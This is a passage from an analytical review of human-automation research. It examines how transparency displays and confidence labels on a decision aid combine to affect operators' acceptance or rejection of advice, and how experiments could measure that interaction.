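This process can fail if the operator overlooks the label, or rejects the advice outright instead of checking it. Operators who look for longer may still miss the error, or may find a harmless error and reject good advice because of it. If they find nothing wrong, they have a reason to accept advice that the label had cast doubt on. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore predicted that transparency would help operators both accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice on "somewhat confident" missions.

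Even if every step works, the amplification may be small. Suppose operators without labels check 70% of missions. With labels, they check 90% of the "somewhat confident" missions and 50% of the "highly confident" ones, so the total number of checks stays the same. When they check, they catch a wrong recommendation 75% of the time with low transparency and 90% with high transparency, and they accept whatever they don't check. These percentages are invented, but the numbers of errors come from the vehicle task.

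| Errors caught in 100 missions | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| No labels (25 errors) | 13.1 | 15.8 |
| Labels, "somewhat confident" missions (20 errors) | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| Labels, "highly confident" missions (5 errors) | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Labels, all missions (25 errors) | 15.4 | 18.5 |

The labels help operators catch 2.3 more errors per 100 missions with low transparency and 2.7 more with high transparency. Each cue has a sizeable effect on its own, but the extra benefit from combining them is less than half an error per 100 missions. This interaction is small because it is the change in how often operators check multiplied by the change in how often a check succeeds, and both are fractions.

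Labels also lead operators to miss more of the aid's confident errors. With high transparency and no labels, these operators would catch about 3.2 of the five errors that the aid makes when "highly confident". With labels they would catch 2.3, because they check those missions less often and transparency can't help them if they don't read the explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues thought that transparency might protect against this harm, but they also noted Gegoff and colleagues' suspicion that people using a highly reliable aid had not examined its explanations closely enough.

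The problem could be worse with a real aid than with the random labels of the vehicle task. An aid with no data about a storm has no basis for lowering its confidence, so many of the factors it overlooks would lead to errors labelled "highly confident". These are the errors that a missing symbol reveals most plainly, but the label discourages the operator from checking whether a symbol is missing.

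### How an explanation can help with a confidence score

An operator who sees low confidence may also want to know why it is low and whether the reason matters on this occasion. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that transparency could help people use changing confidence information by showing the reasoning behind each recommendation.

Suppose a real aid reports low confidence because its weather data for one route are six hours old. If the explanation includes this reason, an operator who has just heard that the route is clear can disregard the low confidence and accept the advice, while one who has just heard of a storm there can reject it. Without the explanation, neither operator would know that the news is relevant to the aid's low confidence.

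The explanation is less useful if the operator has no such news. If it shows that the recommended vehicle is so far ahead that the weather hardly matters, a well-calculated confidence score for the final recommendation should already reflect that lead and be high. Seeing the reason for low confidence helps the operator most when they know something the aid does not. The vehicle task can't test this use of the explanation because the labels are random and the graphs can't show a reason for them.

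### When operators skip one of the cues

An operator who finds the label a good enough guide may decide that the graphs add too little to be worth checking. The simplest rule for using the label is to accept confident advice and reject the rest.

Whether that rule works depends on how often low-confidence advice is wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which some pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice about ice on their aircraft. That advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it all was better than accepting it all. In the vehicle task, even "somewhat confident" advice is usually right, so the same rule would cause more errors than it prevented.

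An operator could instead read the graphs and ignore the label, though saving effort is unlikely to be the reason. They might trust their own check more than the aid's estimate, or the graphs might already have shown whether the advice is right. An operator who has seen that an overlooked storm reverses the result learns little from being told that such advice is right 90% of the time.

### The cost of checking an explanation

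Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, give a similar account of how people use advice from AI. They argue that people either rely on the advice or engage with the task, by solving it themselves or by verifying the advice. People choose by weighing the effort of each strategy against its likely rewards, though not necessarily consciously. In their account, an explanation reduces misuse only if it makes engaging sufficiently easier or more rewarding.

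The account was meant to explain why explanations had not reduced misuse in earlier experiments. In one, people answered reading-comprehension questions, and reading the machine's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, they estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and checking the machine's list of ingredients was about as hard as guessing the total. Because the explanations saved so little effort, people often just accepted the machine's answer.

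Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not affect misuse when the maze was easy, but reduced it in harder mazes. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also accepted wrong advice less often when they earned more for a correct answer. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to use or were for harder mazes.

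These results support the idea that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but the studies varied effort and rewards, not the confidence attached to each answer. If the same idea applies to confidence labels, low confidence should work like a higher payment, because it raises the expected reward for checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues also left out trust and the satisfaction of doing a task well, which could both affect how people respond to a label.

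They mention another possible reason for the earlier results, which is that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust. An operator might glance at three neat bar graphs, assume that the aid has been thorough, and accept its advice without comparing anything with the map. The graphs would then have the same effect as a confidence label that always reads "high". Adding a real confidence label would not necessarily make this operator check more.

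An explanation can also be easy to read but give the operator no way to tell whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations of AI advice are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, so spelling out the machine's reasoning is not enough. A line drawn through a maze passes this test because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The bar graphs in the vehicle task also pass because the map shows which factors should appear and how large they are.

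Without the map, the operator could still see that the aid had added ten minutes for rain, but not that it should have added 14. A "somewhat confident" label might then make the operator study the graphs for longer without finding the error. The label would be a better guide than the graphs to whether the advice was right, and skipping the graphs would be sensible. Fok and Weld believe that most tasks do not allow easy verification, however the advice is explained. If they are right, the vehicle task is unusually favourable to amplification, and a positive result there might not apply to many other kinds of work.

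Their claim may be too strong for the case of the old weather data. There the explanation shows the operator which piece of outside knowledge is relevant, which could improve the decision even though the operator can't use the explanation to verify the whole recommendation.

### How much more checking should low confidence produce?

All these theories imply that operators should check more when confidence is low, provided that checking can reveal errors, but they don't establish how much more. The formula used earlier for the vehicle task gives the benefit of a check for an ideal operator, assuming a d′ of 1.8 with low transparency and 2.15 with high transparency. The table shows how many percentage points a check adds to the share of correct decisions, compared with accepting the advice unchecked.

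| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly confident" missions | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Missions without labels | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| "Somewhat confident" missions | 22.2 | 26.3 |

When transparency is low, checking the advice is about ten times as valuable on a "somewhat confident" mission as on a "highly confident" one, although the advice is only four times as likely to be wrong. The difference in value is larger because an imperfect check seldom finds strong enough evidence to justify rejecting "highly confident" advice.

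Whether a check is worthwhile still depends on the effort it takes, which transparency can change. Suppose that, with low transparency, a check is worth the effort only if it improves accuracy by more than five percentage points, so the operator should check only the "somewhat confident" missions. If the bar graphs make checking easier and lower that threshold to three points, checking becomes worthwhile on every mission, and the label no longer determines where to look. Transparency can therefore make the label partly redundant by making checks easier, even while it makes each check more effective.

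Applying this calculation to real operators requires knowing how they value their effort. The threshold rule also treats checking as all or nothing, whereas an operator can compare just one of the six bars with the map, or all of them. SEEV allows for gradual changes in attention, but its weights have to be supplied. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account predicts that people will engage more when the benefits rise, but it doesn't quantify the trade-off between confidence and effort. Fok and Weld's argument addresses whether checking can succeed, not how much people will check.

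The theories are hard to refute. If operators don't check more when confidence is low, they may have ignored the label, already been checking everything, or found no check worth the effort.

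## Which experiments can separate the accounts?

An experiment on two cues has to measure how people perform with neither cue, with each one alone and with both. A 2 × 2 factorial design does this by crossing transparency (low or high) with confidence labels (absent or present). The table shows three possible results, using invented percentages of correct decisions.

| | Additive | Redundant | Amplifying |
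|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, no labels | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| High transparency, no labels | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Low transparency, labels | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| High transparency, labels | 88 | 86 | 91 |
| Gain from transparency without labels | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gain from transparency with labels | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Interaction | 0 | −2 | +3 |

The interaction is the gain from transparency with labels minus the gain without them. It also equals the gain from labels with high transparency minus the gain from labels with low transparency. In the redundant case, the labels add 1 point with high transparency and 3 points with low transparency, so the interaction is again −2.

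Tatasciore and colleagues used this design for the vehicle task. Every participant worked with both levels of transparency, but only about half received the labels. Such an experiment can show whether the cues help more together than separately for these people on this task, but not how people used them.

An interaction of zero is especially ambiguous. Suppose transparency adds 6 points for everyone without labels. Among people with labels, half rely on the label and gain only 2 points from transparency, while the other half study the graphs more closely and gain 10. The average gain is still 6, as if everyone had used the two cues independently. The experimenters can't tell which participants did which, because nobody worked both with and without labels.

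The same person may also use an aid's advice on some trials and the raw information on others. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Kneeland and colleagues in which people seldom combined the two and seemed to switch between them from trial to trial.

Even a clear interaction would not identify the mechanism. The ideal operator in the earlier calculation never changes how closely they look at anything, yet shows amplification when transparency turns a poor check into a fair one and redundancy when it turns a fair check into a good one.

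### Comparing missions with different labels

Within the group that has confidence labels, researchers can also test whether transparency helps more on "somewhat confident" missions than on "highly confident" ones. The table shows how each measure should change when transparency goes from low to high.

| | Operators use the cues independently | The label replaces the graphs | The label directs attention to the graphs |
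|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Rises at both confidence levels | No change at either level | Rises mainly when confidence is low |
| Correct rejection rate | Rises at both levels | No change at either level | Rises mainly when confidence is low |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Rises about equally at both levels | No change at either level | Rises mainly when confidence is low |
| Response bias (c) | Similar small change at both levels | No change at either level | Little change at either level |
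| Decision time | Similar change at both levels | No change at either level | Could go either way when confidence is low; little change when it is high |

The attention account makes the most distinctive prediction, that hits and correct rejections both rise on low-confidence missions. If correct rejections rise while hits fall, operators may simply have become less willing to agree with the automation. Decision time is a weak test because low confidence should make people study the graphs longer, while the graphs make each check quicker.

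Under all three accounts, the label itself can shift response bias (c), so a difference in bias between the two kinds of mission shows only that people read the label. People may also decide more slowly on "somewhat confident" missions just because they hesitate, so slower decisions don't prove that they are checking.

The comparison also needs the group without labels. The invented operators from the previous section checked "somewhat confident" missions more often and "highly confident" ones less often. Transparency raised their correct rejection rate by 13.5 percentage points on "somewhat confident" missions and 7.5 on "highly confident" ones, a difference of 6. Without labels, the gain was 10.5, so the first label had increased the benefit of transparency and the second had reduced it. The 6-point difference alone can't show this, because it would be the same if the gains with labels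 were 16.5 and 10.5, which is pure amplification, or 10.5 and 4.5, which is pure substitution.

Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment allows this comparison, at least in principle. Each set of four participants received the same missions in the same order, but only two of the four saw labels. Researchers can therefore check how participants without labels decided on the missions that were labelled "somewhat confident" for the others.

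The comparison between missions could also miss real amplification. If the labels increased the benefit of transparency by the same amount at both confidence levels, this comparison would show no interaction even though the cues amplified each other. Only the comparison with the unlabelled group would show the amplification.

Comparing sensitivity (d′) between the two kinds of mission needs care because they contain different numbers of incorrect recommendations. The usual adjustment for rates of 0% and 100% gives a perfect operator a d′ of 4.09 when 30 recommendations are correct and 20 are incorrect, but 3.57 when 45 are correct and 5 are incorrect. An operator who never made a mistake would therefore seem worse at judging "highly confident" advice.

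### Observing how operators use the cues

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by using an eye tracker to record what people look at. If low confidence directs attention, people should look longer at the graphs on "somewhat confident" missions than on the same missions without a label. The order of their looks can also help show whether they are verifying a number, which requires looking at the map as well as the graphs. Someone who goes back and forth between a bar and the matching symbol on the map is probably doing this.

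A cheaper method is to cover each graph until the operator clicks on it, so that the computer logs which graphs they opened and for how long. This leaves less doubt about what they saw, but clicking takes effort. Under the threshold rule from the previous section, even a little extra effort could make "highly confident" advice no longer worth checking, and the experiment would then create the pattern it was meant to detect.

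In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore and colleagues let people decide on each mission whether to see the high-transparency display. In the first experiment, 73 participants studied the map and weights for six seconds, rated the mission's difficulty and then chose a display before seeing the advice. They chose high transparency on 39% of missions. They rated those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the rest. In the second experiment, 88 participants saw the advice with low transparency and could click for more at any time, which they did on 43% of missions.

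These averages combine people with very different habits. In the second experiment, 21 people never asked for the extra display, 12 asked every time and 55 asked on some missions. A confidence label couldn't direct the attention of those who always or never asked unless it changed that habit.

Neither experiment included confidence labels, but adding them to the second would directly test the attention account. If that account is right, operators should ask for the graphs more often when the aid is only "somewhat confident". The first experiment would need a change, because people chose the display before they saw any advice.

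It would be wrong to judge the graphs by comparing missions on which people asked for them with the rest, because people probably asked for help on the harder missions. Tatasciore and colleagues avoided this comparison for that reason. Assigning the labels at random avoids the problem, since the experimenter can compare all "somewhat confident" missions with all matching unlabelled ones, whether or not the operator opened the graphs.

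A staged display measures how much each cue adds. The operator sees the advice and gives a provisional answer, then sees one cue and answers again, then sees the other and gives a final answer. Half of the participants should see the label first and half the graphs first. If accuracy goes from 80% to 83% with the label and then to 86% with the graphs, the graphs added 3 points. If the other order gives 85% after the graphs and 86% at the end, the graphs added 5 points on their own, so the cues are partly redundant. But staging makes everyone look at both cues, so it can't show whether people would choose to. Giving an early answer may also make them reluctant to change it.

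Asking operators why they made their decisions also helps. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, participants chose a plan and judged whether the aid had displayed accurate information. Accepting good advice counted as a hit only if they also judged the information correctly. If confidence labels were added, this method would help distinguish people who rejected advice because they had found an error from those who rejected it because the label showed low confidence. The drawback is that the question prompts people to examine the explanation, and these participants had 60 seconds for each mission.

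### Changing how trustworthy each cue is

When both cues are informative, an operator can do well by using either one. Experimenters can find out which cue operators rely on by making one misleading.

An experiment could teach people that the labels mean 60% and 90% when the advice is actually right 75% of the time with either label. Someone who used the labels would then be too suspicious on half of the missions and too trusting on the other half. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, this miscalibration would lower the accuracy of an ideal operator who believed the labels by 1.9 percentage points with low transparency and 1.5 with high transparency. The loss would therefore be slightly smaller with high transparency even if people checked exactly as before, so only a much larger difference would suggest that they had used the graphs to check the labels.

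Varying the accuracy of low-confidence advice could also help separate the accounts. If people are sensible about using the confidence label instead of the graphs, they should do so much more when low-confidence advice is right 25% of the time, as in McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots, than when it is right 60% of the time. Tatasciore and colleagues also suggest making low-confidence advice rare, which might make it more noticeable.

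Experimenters can instead hide some errors from the explanation. On some missions, unlike in the vehicle task, the graphs would be accurate but the aid would combine the scores with the wrong weights, which the display would not show. Operators who read the graphs should catch a larger share of the visible errors than of the hidden ones, while those who rely on the label should catch equal shares of both. If operators catch 80% of visible errors and 55% of hidden ones on "somewhat confident" missions, but 60% and 50% on "highly confident" ones, the label has probably changed how much they use the graphs. This comparison requires the two kinds of error to be equally hard to find without the graphs.

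Missions on which the graphs and the confidence label conflict show which cue has more influence. The label might read "highly confident" when an important symbol is missing from the graphs, or only "somewhat confident" when everything is in order. The random labels in the vehicle task already produce such conflicts, but "highly confident" errors are rare. Adding more of these errors would make the test more precise, but it would also change what the label means, and participants who received feedback after each mission would probably notice.

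### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether two cues interact can depend on the unit of measurement. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100-kilometre drive. Increasing speed from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so there is a large interaction in travel time and none in speed.

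The same thing happens with hit rates. Suppose transparency raises the hit rate from 80% to 88% without labels and from 90% to 95% with them, while the false alarm rate stays at 30%. The gain falls from 8 to 5 percentage points, so the cues look redundant. But d′ rises by 0.33 without labels and by 0.36 with them, so by that measure the cues slightly amplify each other. The statistics blog Data Colada similarly warns that in logit and probit regression, two common methods for analysing yes-or-no decisions, the estimated interaction can have the opposite sign to the interaction in the outcome itself.

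Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made the general argument with an imagined memory experiment in which the share of correct answers fell faster over time in one condition than in another. Whether people also forgot faster in that condition depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus drew four plausible curves for this relation. Under two of them, people did forget faster in that condition. Under another, the rates of forgetting were equal, and under the last, people forgot more slowly in that condition.

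An interaction of this kind is called removable, because stretching the scale in some way can make it disappear. The exceptions are crossover interactions, in which one factor reverses the effect of the other. If labels reduced accuracy with low transparency and increased it with high transparency, no change of scale that preserved the order of the results could remove the interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant 2 × 2 interactions in one year of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable.

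They treat a third pattern as borderline, in which one factor has no effect at one level of the other. The strictest form of amplification would produce this pattern, because labels would be useless under low transparency and helpful under high transparency. To claim it, researchers would need good evidence that labels really have no effect under low transparency.

Removable interactions are still meaningful to a designer, who can count how many correct decisions the labels add to a transparent display without relying on a theory of the mind. This count also fits the economists' definition of substitutes and complements, which compares payoffs. Claims about mechanism, such as "the labels made people check more closely", are harder to support because nobody knows how closeness of checking translates into percentages. Researchers should at least report whether the interaction has the same direction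 in hits, correct rejections and d′.

Ceiling effects make the problem worse. If operators miss 16% of good advice with neither cue, and each cue halves the misses whether or not the other is present, they will miss 8% with one cue and 4% with both. The first cue raises the hit rate by 8 points and the second by only 4, which looks like redundancy but may only reflect that there was little left to improve. Wagenmakers and colleagues add that small differences are hard to detect when performance is near the maximum, so failing to find an effect there is weak evidence that it is absent. Harder missions would leave more room for improvement.

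### How many people an interaction needs

Estimating an interaction takes a much larger sample than estimating a main effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gets its number by assuming that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. The main effect of transparency is the average of its gains with and without labels, while the interaction is the difference between those gains. In a balanced experiment, the difference has twice the standard error of the average. An interaction half as large as the main effect is therefore only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Because precision improves with the square root of the sample size, making up that factor of four takes 16 times the sample. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have roughly a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction.

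The number of participants needed depends on how large an interaction researchers expect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* distinguishes 12 types of interaction and notes that the expected size depends on the interaction's shape. Data Colada calculates that if a second factor weakens an effect by 70%, an experiment with two conditions and 100 participants would need 800 in a 2 × 2 design to keep the same power. This applies when each person takes part in only one condition.

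Tatasciore and colleagues' design is more efficient because it compares low and high transparency within each participant. Even so, with 65 people in each group and the spread of individual gains that their results imply, the interaction in d′ would have to be about 0.39 to have an 80% chance of being detected. Transparency raised d′ by about 0.35 on average, so an experiment of that size can detect the effect of labels if they remove almost all of transparency's benefit, but would often miss it if they only halve that benefit.

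The attention account may predict a much smaller interaction. For the invented operators in the previous section, having both cues raises the correct rejection rate by an extra 1.8 percentage points. Detecting this with 80% power would take about 850 people in each group, even if everyone had the same ability and habits.

Comparing missions within the labelled group is easier, because the difference to detect is 6 points instead of 1.8. Under the same assumptions, it would take about 250 people. More than four fifths of the noise in that comparison comes from the "highly confident" errors, and each block has only five of those. Giving everyone twice as many missions would halve the number of people needed, although they would also get more practice and might become more bored.

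Small samples make it easier to mistakenly infer an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and the other isn't, an error that Data Colada considers very common. Suppose transparency raises d′ by 0.30 without labels and by 0.24 with them, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.14. Only the 0.30 gain is statistically significant. But the difference between the gains is just 0.06, with a standard error of 0.20, so there is no evidence that the labels changed the effect of transparency.

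### Evidence that there is no interaction

An equivalence test can provide evidence that two cues are additive. Researchers decide beforehand on the smallest interaction that would matter in either direction, and conclude that the true interaction is negligible only if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those limits. A p value above 0.05 for the interaction doesn't show additivity, since a small or noisy experiment will usually produce one whether or not the cues interact.

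Suppose the estimated interaction in d′ is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.14, which gives a 90% interval from −0.18 to 0.28. If an interaction of 0.2 would matter to a designer, the experiment hasn't ruled it out.

Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for this purpose because they can measure support for an effect of zero. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, so the result depends on the size of the interaction that the rival hypothesis predicts. If it predicts interactions of around 0.2 in either direction, the result above favours zero by only 1.7 to 1, which is hardly any evidence. If it predicts interactions of around 1, the same result favours zero by nearly 7 to 1, because the rival hypothesis gave more probability to large effects that didn't occur. (Both figures use a normal distribution centred on zero for the interaction under the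 rival hypothesis.) The narrower hypothesis is fairer to test, since every calculation so far suggests that a real interaction would be small. A Bayes factor that favours zero would still not rule out a mixture of operators whose strategies cancel out.

### Comparing response times with a prediction

The methods so far mostly concern accuracy, but cues can also affect how quickly people decide. Average response times are a poor measure of this because, as Yamani and McCarley (2016) point out in *Workload Capacity*, they mix the person's influence with the aid's and may hide a change in strategy. Their alternative is workload capacity analysis, which predicts how fast people would respond with two sources if each worked as it does alone.

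Suppose that eight seconds after a mission starts, 40% of operators with source A have decided and 30% of those with source B have. If people with both respond as soon as either source gives them an answer, and the sources don't affect each other, the share still undecided should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. So 58% should have decided. The capacity coefficient compares the actual result with this prediction. Writing F(t) for the share of decisions made by time t,

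C(t) = ln[1 − F_AB(t)] / (ln[1 − F_A(t)] + ln[1 − F_B(t)])

If 58% have decided, C is 1, and researchers call capacity unlimited. If 50% have, C is 0.80 and capacity is limited, which suggests that the sources interfere with each other. If 70% have, C is 1.39, or super capacity, which suggests that they help each other. A different version of C applies when people wait for both sources before responding. In that case, only 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, should have decided by then.

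Yamani and McCarley used both versions in a task that required fast decisions. They found that an aid's diagnosis made people respond sooner, and that people didn't slow their own decisions to wait for it. *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency* (Fallon, Blaha and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to explanations, but presented data from only one participant, as a demonstration.

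Zhang and colleagues used a version of the capacity coefficient that needs only one baseline. People judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, with or without advice from an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. The coefficient is ln F(t) without advice divided by ln F(t) with it, where F(t) is the share of people who have answered by time t. If that share is 50% without advice and 60% with it, the coefficient is 1.36. On average, correct advice left capacity unlimited, so people processed the shapes as efficiently as they did without advice. Incorrect advice made capacity limited on easy shapes, and on all shapes when aids of different reliability appeared in random order.

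This version suits the vehicle task better than the two-source formula does. A label is useless without the recommendation, so there is no natural "label only" condition. Researchers could instead compare graphs with and without a label. They would need far more data than the vehicle task provided. Its participants completed 200 missions of up to 25 seconds, while participants in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment each made 1,200 quick judgements.

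Limited capacity would not necessarily mean that the cues were redundant. If a "somewhat confident" label makes people study the graphs and find the error, they will be slower but more often right, as the attention account predicts. *Assessment functions* address this problem by combining response times with accuracy. *Assessment Function Analysis of Human-Automation Team Performance* applied them to an earlier experiment by Yamani and McCarley in which people judged lengths with an aid.

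## What does each cue do when it is shown alone?

Most experiments have tested either transparency or automation confidence, not both, so they can't measure an interaction, but they do limit what it could be. If transparency alone lets operators judge 98% of the advice correctly, a confidence label can add at most two percentage points. If a label alone adds nothing, making the display transparent can't reduce the label's value to an ideal operator, so the cues must be additive or amplify each other. Real operators are harder to predict, because an extra cue can distract or mislead them and make their judgments worse.

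### The average effect of transparency

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, about half of them military. In six of these, people had to judge proposals from an aid, as in the vehicle task. Transparency made decisions more accurate in three of the six and less accurate in none. It made decisions faster in two experiments, slower in one and had no effect on speed in another.

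None of the six found a change in workload, although extra information might be expected to increase it. Only two of the 17 experiments found an increase. In one, people's eyes rested on the display for longer at a time. In the other, people rated the work as more physically demanding, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading.

The evidence has weaknesses. Twelve of the experiments used students or other non-experts, and the smallest had only ten participants. Van de Merwe and colleagues couldn't calculate an average effect, because some of the experiments reported too few statistics.

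Two meta-analyses reached different conclusions about whether transparency improves performance. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found that transparency improved accuracy and speed and made people depend more on the automation. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, by Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, describes this gain in accuracy as large in its introduction but small to medium in its discussion, so the size of the gain is unclear from that account. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

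These results are compatible if some transparent displays help a lot and others hardly at all. An average over such different displays is a poor estimate of the effect of any one of them. For tasks in which people accept or reject advice, a modest gain in accuracy seems the best guess.

### More agreement with the aid

Overall accuracy can improve even when people fail to catch incorrect advice. Tatasciore and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with uninhabited vehicles in which transparency made people better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, but also more inclined to agree with advice in general. Most of the improvement came from accepting correct advice rather than rejecting incorrect advice. In another experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with a more transparent display rejected less of the incorrect advice and were worse at telling it from correct advice.

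Van de Merwe and colleagues found no experiment in which decisions became less accurate with transparency, so such harm may be uncommon. They conclude that transparency helped people both accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones in three of the experiments, but their detailed results report the two gains separately for only one of these.

In another experiment in the review, airline pilots judged an aid's suggestions for diverting aircraft to other landing sites. The pilots checked the suggestions less when the aid was more transparent. Checking less is sensible if the display makes each check more informative, but dangerous if it only reassures the pilots.

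If transparency mainly encourages agreement, it overlaps more with confidence than in the earlier calculations, which assumed that it improves the operator's check.

### When transparency has costs

The review's clearest example of a drawback comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), in which Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments with licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the automation's activity beside the components it controlled, supplemented by dedicated displays and spoken messages. Operators responded faster to faults, detected more of them and found the work less complex.

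In the third experiment, an automated agent ran a start-up of the whole plant, and extra screens listed its past, current and planned actions. Operators with these screens detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less of the system information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest the operators struggled to monitor the plant and the agent together, and the separate screens drew their attention away. But the type of automation and the layout both changed, so the experiments can't show which was responsible.

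A recent US Army report also concludes that transparency has drawbacks, but its data mostly suggest otherwise. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators did four simulated cockpit tasks at once. When the automation estimated that a pilot was overloaded, it either offered to take over a task or did so automatically. In the transparent condition, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching automation on and off. The panel also gave the pilot some control over how the automation made these decisions.

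Pilots scored better at multitasking and monitoring with the panel than without it. Multitasking efficiency rose from about 0.63 to 0.80, and the monitoring score from about 65 to 67. These were the only two workload measures that differed reliably, and the pilots' own ratings of their workload averaged about 61 out of 100 in both conditions. Vogl and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the panel increased workload and made pilots worse at multitasking and monitoring. They may have read their combined workload result backwards, because they reversed the signs of the two scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, then combined them with other measures using a method that doesn't fix whether a higher combined score means more or less workload.

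The pilots did score lower on comprehension with the panel. When the researchers froze the simulation to ask about the current situation, the comprehension score fell from about 0.78 without the panel to 0.70 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for predicting what would happen next rose from about 0.29 to 0.63, although the report's summary describes the display without the panel as better on both measures. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that transparency overloads pilots, but it suggests that an extra panel can improve one kind of awareness while reducing another.

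### Confidence that should reverse the decision

Research on aircraft icing shows why pilots might need to know how far to trust an aid. In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder reported in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* that accurate advice helped pilots handle icing, but inaccurate advice left them worse off than pilots with no aid. The harm was particularly large when the aid recommended an action instead of describing the problem.

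McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing a decision aid's confidence would help pilots. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence, updated continually. The pilots with the confidence display had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

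This is the strongest result in favour of showing confidence alone, but the display had an unusual advantage. Low-confidence advice was correct only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well just by rejecting it. Tatasciore and colleagues report that high-confidence advice was correct 89% of the time.

We can estimate how much such a label helps by assuming a choice between two options and an even split, which is invented, between high- and low-confidence advice. A pilot who accepts all the advice is right 57% of the time, while one who rejects the low-confidence advice is right 82% of the time, a gain of 25 percentage points without any checking. The labels in the vehicle task, by contrast, do not improve accuracy unless the operator checks the advice.

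The gain is much smaller for a pilot who can also check the advice. The formula used earlier for the vehicle task gives a gain from the label of 6.6 points if the pilot's check has a d′ of 1.8, and 4.8 points if transparency raises d′ to 2.15. Confidence information that should reverse the decision is therefore very valuable when shown alone, but partly redundant with a good explanation.

People may still not use such information fully. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then gave its confidence that the image contained an enemy target as 75%, 50% or 25%. These figures were accurate, so 25% meant there was probably no target. Some trials had no aid.

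With clear images, the students reported a target on 77% of trials when the aid was 75% confident, 52% when it was 50% confident and 34% when it was 25% confident. They also made more false alarms when the aid was more confident. They reported a target on 63% of empty images at the highest confidence level and 26% at the lowest, compared with 36% without the aid.

These figures imply that the students were right about 70% of the time at both the highest and lowest levels. They could have reached 75% by always answering "target" at the highest level and "no target" at the lowest. They adjusted their answers in the right direction, but they too often trusted their own impressions of an image shown for one second over accurate confidence information.

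The same confidence figure also influenced students more when the aid had a better reputation. Spain and Bliss described the aid to some students as an advanced expert system and to others as obsolete. With poor images and 75% confidence, the first group reported a target on 85% of trials and the second on 74%. The experiment shows that people respond to a confidence figure, but not that showing one improves their decisions, because it didn't include an aid that gave advice without one.

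### Confidence that leaves the advice more likely right than wrong

Confidence information has helped less when even the weakest advice is worth accepting. In experiments published in 2017 and 2019, Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. An aid gave advice and showed the strength of its evidence as a numerical rating, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1 or a percentage. Tatasciore and colleagues report that none of these improved people's use of the aid.

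The task itself is a better explanation than poor wording, which is unlikely because several formats failed. A well-calibrated aid that names the more likely colour is always at least 50% confident, so its confidence alone never justifies choosing the other colour. It can only help people decide how much weight to give their own impression, which they tend to do poorly. Pharmer and colleagues note that, in earlier research, people relied more on an aid as it became more reliable, but fell further short of how much they should have relied on it.

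Pharmer and colleagues found a similar result in a ship-steering task. Students working online controlled a ship that was usually on course for a collision. An aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course, and they had eight seconds to respond. Caskade recommended the turn with the smaller total penalty for passing too close to the other ship, straying from the planned route and departing from the international rules, which favour turning right to pass behind.

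Their first experiment tested an explanation given in advance. In the instructions, 72 students were told which factors Caskade took into account, including the rules. Caskade gave wrong advice on four of the 32 occasions when a turn was needed. The students followed 72% of its correct advice to turn, and did so more often for right turns (82%) than for left turns (61%).

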